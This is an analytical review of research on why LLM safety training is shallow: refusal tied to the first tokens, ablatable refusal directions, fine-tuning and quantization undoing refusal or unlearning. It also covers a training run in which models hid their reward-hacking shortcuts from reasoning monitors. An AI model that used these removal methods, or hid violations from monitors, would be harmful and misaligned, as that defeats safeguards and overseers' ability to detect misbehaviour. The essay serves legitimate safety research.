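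Refusals tend to begin in the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1 percent of 330 harmful requests. Its base model, the version from before safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but to only 2.1 percent when Qi and colleagues made each reply begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the rate for Google's base Gemma-7B from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. The base models had learned in pretraining that a sentence that opens with an apology seldom goes on to give instructions. Safety training can therefore produce refusals just by making such an opening likely.

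A little arithmetic shows how much such a change can hide. The probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{\text{rest}} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose a model begins a certain reply with probability 0.5 and, once it has begun, finishes it with probability 0.8, so the probability of the full reply is 0.4. If training lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the full reply falls to 0.0008. The full reply is now 500 times less likely, but the model is still as likely to finish it once it has begun.

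Safety training seems to suppress harmful answers in real chat models largely by changing how responses begin. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the chat and base models assigned to each token of a harmful answer, and found that the two differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases. With forty tokens, it did so in 57.0 percent.

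Qi and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of replies that appear in training. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse partway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once nearly all its replies to harmful requests open with a refusal, training has few half-finished harmful answers to penalize.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. They argue that learning to predict text token by token corrects early tokens more strongly than later ones, whatever the method of safety training. As evidence of unfinished learning, they count "base-favored" tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. At later positions, these were mostly punctuation, line breaks and other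 formatting, and few were harmful in themselves.

This evidence is weak. A token is base-favored if its probability is lower in the safety-trained model, so the count includes tokens that training has successfully suppressed. Because probabilities sum to one, some tokens must be base-favored wherever the two models differ at all. The comparison also paired the Llama 3.1 base model with the Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

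Changing the examples makes safety training deeper, which favors Qi and colleagues' explanation. They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, mixed with harmless requests. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent. With forty tokens supplied, it fell from 57.0 to 4.5 percent. The model still learned token by token, so learning that way does not make shallow training inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from a staged form of preference training. On average across three models, the staged form suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form did.

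A model's internal response to harm may run deep even where the change in its output is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a test in which researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a reply, then examined the model's internal state at that point. The further the reply had gone, the more clearly this state distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones. A model can therefore continue writing a harmful text despite a clear internal signal that the text is harmful.

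### A direction for refusal

A language model represents each token it processes as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many researchers think concepts correspond to directions in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages as a candidate direction. They did this at many places in the model and kept the candidate that worked best.

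They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Erasing it from the activations made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Erasing the direction had little effect on general ability. Llama-3 70B's score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 79.9 to 79.8 percent, although its score on a test of common falsehoods fell from 61.8 to 59.5 percent.

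The refusal direction is the closest thing to Hsp90 found inside language models so far, because researchers can remove it and leave the rest of the model nearly unchanged. But it works more like a switch than a buffer. Removing it shifts a model's average behavior, from refusing most harmful requests to answering many of them. A shortage of Hsp90, by contrast, affected different strains of fly in different ways. Arditi and colleagues did not test whether removing the direction also makes behavior more sensitive to other disturbances.

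A system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, can also prevent harmful answers after the direction is removed. Arditi and colleagues separately tested the altered models on 159 harmful requests, with and without their default system prompts. Llama-2 70B without the direction gave harmful answers to 62.9 percent of the requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 4.4 percent with its default one, which contains explicit safety guidelines. Alibaba's Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to more than 70 percent either way.

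In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some of the prompts were harmful, and others were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, with about the same increase in refusals of harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

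Erasing directions gave a less uniform result. When Joad and colleagues erased the direction for safety refusals, those refusals fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the incomplete, unsupported and humanizing requests. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal much more broadly. Refusal therefore seems to have a shared component and others that depend on the reason for refusing.

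It is also unclear what the original direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, which would fit the yoga reply. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it. Some prompts that prevent refusal leave the harmfulness signal in place.

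*Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (2025) found no set of directions, in the weights or activations of five open models, that governs only safety. Directions that strengthened safe behavior also strengthened unsafe behavior. This result is compatible with the apparently contrary evidence for a single refusal direction if refusing is a fairly simple act that one direction can largely control, while behaving safely draws on most of what a model can do. In that case, the refusal direction explains how a model can stop refusing, but little about its broader character.

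### Toxic components that training bypassed

Erasing a direction shows what a trained model depends on. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what training changes by comparing one model before and after it. They took GPT-2 medium, which is small by present standards and had no chat or safety training, and trained it to avoid insults and obscenities.

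Each layer of GPT-2 medium contains a block of 4,096 components that add something to the activations $x$. The block's output is

$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The vector $k_i$ determines when component $i$ responds, and $v_i$ is what the component adds. The function $\sigma$ lets positive numbers through and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. Lee and colleagues found components whose $v_i$ made toxic words more probable. Subtracting just one of these vectors from the model's last layer reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to elicit toxic text.

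They then trained the model on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not, to favor the clean one. The score fell to 0.208, but the weights of the toxic components hardly changed. Instead, many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to a small offset that moved the activations $x$ away from the region where those components respond. For example, if $x \cdot k_i$ is 0.2, the component adds a little of its $v_i$, but if an offset lowers this to −0.1, it adds almost nothing, even though $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the same. Lee and colleagues could make the model toxic again by strengthening the response of a few of these components.

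This is good evidence that the model retained the toxic components, because the researchers had identified them before training it. It is less clear that the training preserved those components in particular, since every set of weights in the model, toxic or not, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. A short round of training with small steps changes nearly all of a model's weights very little, which is enough to explain why the toxic components survived. Longer or harsher training might have removed them.

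### A thin layer over an old ability

Researchers studying GPT-2 had to search for the components that mattered. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this search in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* by building an ability into a model. They considered whether fine-tuning might delete an unwanted ability, hide it with a small change, or strengthen another ability that then takes over.

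In one experiment, researchers used software that turns a short program into the weights of a neural network. The program counted how often a certain letter appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned the network to count a different letter, using examples in which the two counts always differed by the same amount. If every string had three more *b*s than *a*s, for example, a network that originally counted *a*s could get the right answer either by learning to count *b*s or by still counting *a*s and adding three.

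The networks tended to take the shortcut, which gives wrong answers whenever the difference is not three. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If $f$ is the old ability and $g$ is the wrapper, the fine-tuned network computes $g(f(x))$, and $f$ is intact. Removing a few weights or neurons often restored the old behavior. A simple readout from the network's inner layers could also recover the old answer while the network was giving the new one. Further training on some of the original data revived the old ability within a few steps. They found similar results in networks that had learned to count from examples, and in small language models trained on simple children's stories.

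In these experiments, unlike in studies of commercial models, the researchers knew exactly what the network could do before fine-tuning. But they also arranged for the old ability to be useful in the new task, which makes a wrapper the easiest solution. In safety training, by contrast, only some of the old abilities are useful. A model needs to recognize a request for explosives in order to refuse it, so training may well build on that ability. It doesn't need to be able to write the recipe, but that ability may survive because nothing in the training changes it. Jain and colleagues also limited their study to fine-tuning with small steps, typically a tenth to a thousandth of the size used in pretraining. Their results therefore make a thin wrapper plausible for ordinary safety training, but they don't rule out deletion under stronger methods.

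### Training pressure on written reasoning at Google

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. A common problem is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut its designers did not want, such as altering a test so a faulty program passes. In October 2026, Google published results from a training run that put pressure on the written reasoning itself.

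Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the frequency of hacking vocabulary stayed roughly constant. This control is reasonably well matched, and it suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in hacking vocabulary.

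Suppose, as a rough calculation, that there were 100 shortcuts at the start and that their number rose in line with the signs in the solutions, to 126. Silent shortcuts then rose from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. That is a drop of only a tenth, far less than the drop in the vocabulary. Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought the problem was shrinking, when it had probably grown. The pressure on the reasoning may not have caused the growth, since the figures for the comparison run cover only the vocabulary.

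Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a theoretical reason to expect this kind of result. Suppose a model earns $R_v$ by completing a task in a forbidden way and $R_s$ by completing it properly, and pays a penalty $P$ if an imperfect monitor catches the violation, which happens with probability $q$. Training then favors the violation whenever

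$$R_v - qP > R_s.$$

If a violation earns a reward of 10, compliance earns 6, and the penalty for being caught is 20, violating earns more on average when the monitor catches fewer than one in five violations. Training can meet this condition by making violations harder to detect, without making them rarer. In Google's run, a shortcut that the model discussed openly was presumably easier to penalize than one it did not mention, so training could reduce the penalty by removing the discussion. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone.

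OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* reports that basing part of the reward on a monitor of the model's written reasoning can produce more capable and better-behaved models, as long as the training pressure is light. Under enough pressure, the models learn to write reasoning that hides their intent, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

Google's case differs from the others because the shortcuts in its run never stopped, so no later stress was needed to bring them out. GPT-2's toxic components, by contrast, became much less active after training. The shortcuts had fewer outward signs, but anyone who inspected the solutions could have found them.

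### From an intact part to a disposition

A component that survives safety training shows that a behavior is still possible, but it doesn't show that the model is still disposed toward it. The Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, answered 68.6 percent of harmful requests, yet a few words of apology were enough to make it refuse nearly all of them. If being able to produce a behavior were enough to show a hidden disposition toward it, this model would have a hidden disposition to refuse. A more sensible explanation is that pretraining taught the model both to answer and to refuse, and that safety training changes which of the two it usually starts.

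How strongly a behavior suggests a disposition depends on how easily it appears and under what conditions. GPT-2 produced toxic text in response to ordinary prompts before safety training, so the components that survived training are left over from behavior it actually showed. The Llama-2 base model's harmful answers are evidence of the same kind. A dangerous recipe that appears only after researchers erase part of a model's activations is poor evidence of willingness, because the erasure also removes part of what the model uses to decide.

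Internal signs of harmful content are even weaker evidence of a hidden disposition. A model that refuses requests for poisons but answers questions about pesticides must distinguish the two internally. Researchers should therefore expect to find a representation of danger in a model that refuses reliably, and to be able to read hazardous concepts from its activations during a refusal. These findings would support a hidden disposition only if they differed from those in a matched control that refuses equally well but has no such disposition.

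These experiments also provide little evidence about buffering, because the researchers chose their interventions for their effects. Arditi and colleagues tested many candidate directions and kept the one that best prevented refusal. In terms of Waddington's landscape, they searched for the lowest point on the ridge and pushed the ball over it there. The ridge may be high everywhere else, and researchers could find out only by using disturbances they had not selected for their effects, like the mutations in the yeast lines.

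## Why does further fine-tuning undo safety training so quickly?

Fine-tuning can do damage similar to erasing a refusal direction, even when nobody is looking for a weak point. The best-known early demonstration came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, a year before Qi and a partly different team made the argument about the first few tokens. The 2023 team tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, counting how many of 330 harmful requests led to an answer that GPT-4, acting as judge, put in the worst of five grades.

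GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 1.8 percent of the test requests before fine-tuning and to 88.8 percent after fine-tuning on ten harmful requests with harmful answers. Llama-2-7b-Chat went from 0.3 percent to 50.0 percent with ten examples and 80.3 percent with fifty. The ten-example attack cost less than 20 cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five weight updates on Llama.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety training, but by less. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. A similar collection called Dolly had slightly smaller effects. Qi and colleagues suggested that the cause might be catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning when it learns something new. They also thought that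 helpfulness and refusal might be in tension, so that practice at answering makes a model less likely to refuse.

The basic result still holds for newer open models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, found that 13 harmful examples were enough to make three of them much less safe, though Gemma 2 resisted all but one of the six fine-tuning methods they tried.

### A hundred harmless examples

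Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two newer models on only 100 Alpaca examples. When they let every weight change, the rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3 to 63.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. When they instead used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, the rate after the same 100 examples was below 5 percent for both models. After 5,000 examples with LoRA, it was 44.8 percent for Llama and 9.1 percent for Qwen. The loss of refusal therefore depends heavily on how the training changes the weights, as well as on what the examples contain.

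Some of this is general damage. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent after the 100 examples, and to 28.0 percent after 5,000, close to the 25 percent that guessing would give. Qwen is better evidence that refusal is unusually fragile, because it lost most of its refusals while its score fell only from 74.3 to 69.7 percent.

The effect of harmless data also depends on its subject. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that harmful compliance rose from 4.5 percent to 14 percent after fine-tuning on medical data and to 81 percent after fine-tuning on financial data. Safety collapsed within 50 to 250 training steps.

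Guo and colleagues' experiment also provides a rough test of buffering. Before the Alpaca training, they gave some copies of each model extra safety training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, which reduced harmful answers to zero. If safety training buffers behavior, the Alpaca training should have changed these copies less than the originals. On the log-odds scale, the rate of harmful answers rose by 3.8 for the original Llama model and 3.1 for the original Qwen model. A rate of exactly zero has no finite log-odds, but even if the extra-trained copies' true starting rate was as high as 1 percent, their rates rose by 5.0 to 6.4. Extra safety training therefore lowered the starting rate but left the models easier to change, the opposite of buffering. However, the comparison covers only one kind of disturbance, and even the original models had already had safety training from their makers.

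### When answering harmless requests spreads to harmful ones

Most Alpaca examples have nothing to do with refusal, because a safety-trained model would have answered them anyway. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built harmless examples that do involve refusal. They reworded ordinary instructions so that the model tended to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers as the training target. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to answer requests it used to refuse. Wang and colleagues wanted to know when this change extends to requests that really are harmful.

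One experiment with Llama-3.1-8B used harmless instructions with alarming keywords inserted together at the start, together at the end, or scattered. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of these altered instructions that the model refused before training. The second is the percentage of 520 harmful requests that it no longer refused after training.

| Position of keywords | One keyword | Two keywords | Four keywords |
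|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 / 13 | 81 / 9 | 100 / 17 |
| End | 72 / 9 | 64 / 6 | 94 / 5 |
| Scattered | 33 / 11 | 43 / 32 | 91 / 69 |

Four keywords at the end and four scattered keywords caused almost the same number of refusals before training, but very different results afterwards. Wang and colleagues argue that a model can learn to ignore a few odd words in a fixed place and keep refusing everything else. It can't do this when the words are scattered, so the easiest way to fit the examples is to refuse less in general. A single scattered keyword caused few refusals before training, so there was little to unlearn. Each cell comes from one training run, so only the large contrasts are believable.

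Wang and colleagues then rewrote whole instructions, searching for wordings that made a stock refusal more likely. After LoRA training on the rewritten set, Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the 520 harmful requests averaged 2.82 on a harm scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data, which is consistent with Guo and colleagues' result for LoRA, and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data.

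Their best-controlled experiment worded each of 100 instructions in four ways, making four training sets with the same answers. Before training, the model refused 6, 18, 49 and 88 percent of the instructions in the four sets. After training on each set, its harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. Because the sets differed only in the wording of the instructions, neither the answers nor the amount of training can explain the trend, although each set again had only one run.

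These results favor Qi and colleagues' second suggestion, at least for data of this kind. The model learns a lesson about refusing and applies it too widely. Fine-tuning therefore installs some of the new willingness to comply, but it cannot have installed the dangerous content of the answers, because none of the fine-tuning examples contained any.

### The elasticity theorem

Another explanation is based on the amount of data used in each stage of training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call a model elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than its safety training did, can return its behavior to close to what it was before that training. They offer a theorem about why language models should be elastic.

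The theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can store it in few bits, so its compression rate, the compressed length divided by the original length, is a measure of how badly it predicts. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the safety data and $D_3$ the data for later fine-tuning, and define

$$k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}.$$

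If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the compression rates for pretraining and safety data, adjusted to a common scale, then as fine-tuning data is added

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor." The fit to the safety data changes about $k$ times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring. The same force stretches the weaker spring much further.

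The proof assumes that $k$ is very large and $l$ very small, and that the three datasets are statistically independent. It also assumes that text probabilities in every dataset follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters, in which a few texts account for a large share of the total probability. Ji and colleagues call this last assumption the theory's main limitation.

A simplified example, without the Pareto assumption, shows where the factor $k$ comes from. In this example, a model learns only how often to refuse harmful requests. The pretraining data contains a million relevant replies, of which 100,000 are refusals. The safety data contains 10,000 replies, all refusals, so $k = 100$. A model that fits the pooled data as well as possible refuses 110,000 times in 1,010,000, or 10.89 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 fine-tuning replies with no refusals lowers the best rate to 10.88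 percent. Storing a safety reply then takes 0.0014 bits more than before, a change 100 times larger than the 0.000014 bits saved, on average, for a pretraining reply.

This happens because, in the best compromise between the two datasets, the pull of the pretraining data exactly balances the pull of the safety data. There are $k$ times as many pretraining examples, so each safety example must pull $k$ times as hard, and any small shift in the model affects each one $k$ times as much. A shift away from one dataset is a shift toward the other, so the two effects have opposite signs. Ji and colleagues' theorem has both rates rising together, which is impossible at an exact balance, so the size ratio is the reliable part of the result.

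A bigger problem is that the pooled model in the example refuses only 11 percent of harmful requests, whereas real safety-trained models refuse nearly all of them. Real models do so because safety training comes after pretraining, which gives it a strong effect on their behavior despite its small size. The theorem describes a model that learns all the data together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. It therefore can't explain why safety training works at first, which makes it a doubtful guide to why further fine-tuning undoes it.

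Ji and colleagues did train models in sequence. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three kinds of data, saving three versions along the way. They then trained later versions to imitate the output of earlier ones, and earlier versions to imitate later ones. Training loss was lower for later versions imitating earlier ones in all 27 comparisons. Between the first two versions of Llama2-7B trained on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 in that direction and 0.202 in the other, but with safety data some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The two directions also use different texts as targets, so the difference may arise simply because an earlier version's text is easier to predict.

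Ji and colleagues also found that models with more safety training lost it faster at first under harmful fine-tuning, an effect they call rebound. When they reversed the order, training models first to write negative film reviews and then positive ones, the models still rebounded. Rebound evidently doesn't depend on a special tendency toward bad behavior.

### How a harmless update can drift toward refusal

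Fine-tuning on arithmetic can affect refusal, which neither the balance of datasets nor a lesson about refusing explains. A model has billions of weights, so training can move it in billions of independent directions. If refusal depends on only a few of them, an unrelated update should be almost perpendicular, or orthogonal, to those few and have little effect on refusal. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that an update can start out nearly orthogonal to those directions but not remain so.

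Take a model with just two weights, $x$, which matters for arithmetic, and $y$, which matters for refusal. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is

$$L(x, y) = -x + c\,xy.$$

Training moves each weight downhill on this loss. At the start the slope in the $y$ direction is zero, so the first small step changes only $x$. But once $x$ has grown, the slope in the $y$ direction is $cx$, and training begins to push $y$ as well. After a short training time $t$,

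$$x \approx t, \qquad y \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}c\,t^2, \qquad \text{damage} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda y^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda c^2 t^4,$$

where $\lambda$ is how sensitive safe behavior is to changes in $y$. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. A developer who checked the first step and found it harmless would get no warning.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result under three conditions. Safe behavior must be highly sensitive to weight changes along a few directions and barely sensitive to changes along the rest. The first fine-tuning step must be nearly orthogonal to those few directions. The fine-tuning loss must also curve so that later steps turn toward them, as the term $cxy$ makes them do in the example. Early in training, the probability of safe answers then falls by an amount that grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time.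 This fall need not translate directly into a rate of harmful answers.

This kind of decay, which they call inevitable, is inevitable only where the third condition holds. They did not measure the curvature because that would have taken too much compute. They found that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, and they scored how far each finished update reached into those directions. This score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones when all the weights could change, but not with LoRA. An update that pointed in those directions from its first step would also score high, so the result does not test the new part of the theory. Not every fine-tuned model decayed, either. Llama-3.2-3B had an average harm score of 1.11 before fine-tuning. After training on 100 arithmetic problems, its score was 1.38 when all the weights could change and 1.10 with LoRA.

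The experiments on five models that found no separate region for safety make the second condition doubtful. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, identified the directions in which safety training had moved the weights most. They then fine-tuned models on mathematics or on harmful examples and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. This part preserved more of the gain in mathematics, and more of the harmfulness, than an equally large part in random directions. Next they trained on a mixture of four fifths mathematics and one fifth harmful examples, and removed the same directions from the update. Skill at mathematics fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

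So any learning seems to have a large effect along these directions. Springer and colleagues define their directions by how sensitive safe answers are to a change, while Ponkshe and colleagues define theirs by where training moved the weights, so both papers could be right about their own. But if the two sets overlap much, ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights along the sensitive directions from the beginning. It would then damage refusal even without curvature, because refusal depends on the same directions as everything else the model learns.

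### Forgetting or release?

The simplest explanation is that models forget their safety training as they learn new tasks. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety training as the old task and a customer's data as the new one, and shows that standard methods for preventing forgetting also reduce the loss of refusal. The most successful method kept the model's outputs on stored safety examples close to its earlier outputs. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) found that a similar method largely prevented the loss in two models that learned three tasks in a row. These results support the forgetting explanation less than they seem to, because rehearsing refusals should preserve them whatever causes the loss.

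The order of training is more informative. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which a model lost more safety when task training came after safety training than before it. The forgetting explanation predicts this, but so does almost any account in which the latest training has the most influence. Together with the reversed film reviews, the result suggests that safety training is vulnerable in large part because other training follows it.

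A model can forget its safety training and still retain the behavior it had before. If that older behavior comes back as the newer one fades, some of it must have survived. But by the same reasoning, every round of training hides the behavior learned earlier, and a model fine-tuned to write in French has a hidden disposition to write in English. The canalization account is interesting only if safety training hides more of the earlier behavior than ordinary training does, or hides it in a different way.

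A fair test would compare refusal with another habit the model had acquired just as recently. Guo and colleagues ran a similar test by training models on science questions or news articles and then fine-tuning them on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Their scores fell much less than refusal did, which the researchers take as a sign that refusal is especially fragile. In three of the four cases, however, the science or news training had taught the models almost nothing. Llama's science score, for example, went from 92.6 to 90.9 percent. Only Qwen clearly learned something from the news articles, going from 32.1 to 39.4 points, and the Alpaca examples then lowered its score by 1.5 points, about a fifth of the gain. That is one case, and knowing the news doesn't conflict with answering everyday questions the way refusing does. A better control would be a model trained to refuse questions about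 an arbitrary topic, such as cheese. If 100 harmless examples removed that habit just as quickly, the fragility of safety training would have little to do with the behavior it suppresses.

A model that has lost its refusals still has a disposition to refuse, much as the safety-trained model kept a disposition to comply. In Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama, the internal signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying had become stronger still. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero. The compliant version is therefore no more the real model than the refusing one.

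A retained tendency to comply is still the best explanation for part of what happens, since base models answer many harmful requests before any safety training. But there is no matched control model that never had this tendency, so nobody can say how much of the compliance fine-tuning released and how much it created. Wang and colleagues' experiments show that the created share can be considerable.

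The behavior that returns is also narrow. These studies mostly count answers to requests the model should have declined, which is evidence that the model is willing to comply rather than that its character is misaligned. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama refused 3.5 percent of ordinary instructions, compared with 3.0 percent before fine-tuning, so its handling of everyday requests had hardly changed by that measure.

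## Does quantization bring out suppressed behavior?

Unlike fine-tuning, plain rounding doesn't train a model on any examples, so any behavior that appears afterwards must come from what the model had already learned and how the rounding errors happen to change its weights.

### Rounding to a grid

The simplest method replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

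Here $N$ is the number of bits and $\Delta$ is the step between grid points, which depends on the largest weight in the group. Going from eight bits to four makes the step 16 times larger.

Suppose quantization rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1, and training moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.43. Both values round to 0.4, so the change vanishes. If safety training consists of many such small changes, rounding might erase them and leave a quantized version of the model from before that training.

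The example is a little misleading, though, because rounding makes a small update much rougher but doesn't shrink it on average. A weight that moves from 0.446 to 0.456 jumps from 0.4 to 0.5 when rounded to the nearest 0.1. Suppose training raises 100 weights by 0.01 each and the weights are spread evenly between grid points. After rounding, about 90 of them show no change and about ten have jumped by 0.1, so the total movement is 1.0 with or without rounding.

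Quantization can completely erase a fine-tuning update if the weights start on the quantization grid, as they do when someone fine-tunes a model that its maker released in quantized form. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes this case. A stored weight doesn't change until its accumulated update reaches half a grid step.

### Forgotten text that came back

The clearest case of rounding undoing training comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular material, such as a copyrighted book, from a model without retraining it from scratch. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied several unlearning methods to models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then quantized the results. With methods that also try to protect the model's other knowledge, the models retained on average 21 percent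 of the unwanted material before quantization and 83 percent after rounding to four bits. Rounding to eight bits changed little. Two more elaborate 4-bit methods gave almost the same results as plain rounding.

The table gives scores for answering questions about the news articles that the models were supposed to forget.

| Model | Before rounding | After 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the articles | 63.9 | 54.4 |
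| Retrained without the articles | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Unlearned, by four methods | 27.1 to 46.1 | 50.1 to 53.7 |

Quantization released suppressed behavior in the unlearned models. It raised their scores by 5 to 24 points, almost to the level of the quantized original model, but raised the score of the retrained model, which is a matched control, by only 3 points.

Quantization also restored useful knowledge. One unlearning method had lowered a model's score on articles it was supposed to remember to 23.1. Quantization raised the score to 45.8, close to the 48.2 that the original model scored when quantized. So quantization seems to have undone the effects of unlearning as a whole, including the unintended loss of useful knowledge.

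Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the update. Unlearning methods use very small training steps to avoid damaging the model, so most weights of the original and the unlearned model round to the same values. Eight-bit rounding is finer, so it preserves more of the differences. In further tests, rounding restored much less of the unlearned material when the methods used larger steps, which supports the explanation.

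But the loss of the update through rounding can't be the whole explanation if the weights were spread evenly over the quantization grid, because the average change to the weights should then survive. Rounding also moves nearly every weight by far more than unlearning did. An update fitted closely to one set of weights may stop working when those weights shift, even if most of the update remains.

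### A hidden preference for pandas

An update can survive rounding and have a different effect afterwards. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference from data that seems unrelated to it. They told one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer pandas, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained two student models on those numbers. When asked for their favorite animal, the students gave "panda" a probability of about 55 percent, compared with 17 percent for controls trained on numbers from a copy without that instruction.

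Masud and Shefa compared two 4-bit quantization methods. Both preserved more than 99 percent of the fine-tuning update, measured along its original direction, and their rounding errors differed in size by at most 4 percent. Yet one method raised the students' panda probability to about 64 percent and the other lowered it to about 29 percent, while the controls stayed at 17 to 18 percent. When the researchers shuffled one method's errors among neighboring weights, the gap between students and controls ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original size.

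This experiment has a known disposition and a matched control, and rounding could either strengthen the disposition or hide it. How the model learned the preference also mattered. Students trained on text that openly praised pandas, with training stopped when the preference was similarly strong, stayed between 50 and 53 percent under both 4-bit methods. This result covers only one preference in one model, but it suggests that dispositions that look equally strong can differ greatly in how well they are buffered.

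### Does a rounded model return to its pretrained state?

If safety training behaved like unlearning, quantizing a chat model should move it back toward its pretrained version. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*. On a multiple-choice safety test, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.3 percent and the safety-trained version scored 62.6 percent. After the best existing method they tested quantized its weights and activations to 4 bits, the safety-trained version scored 57.5 percent, losing about two fifths of the gain.

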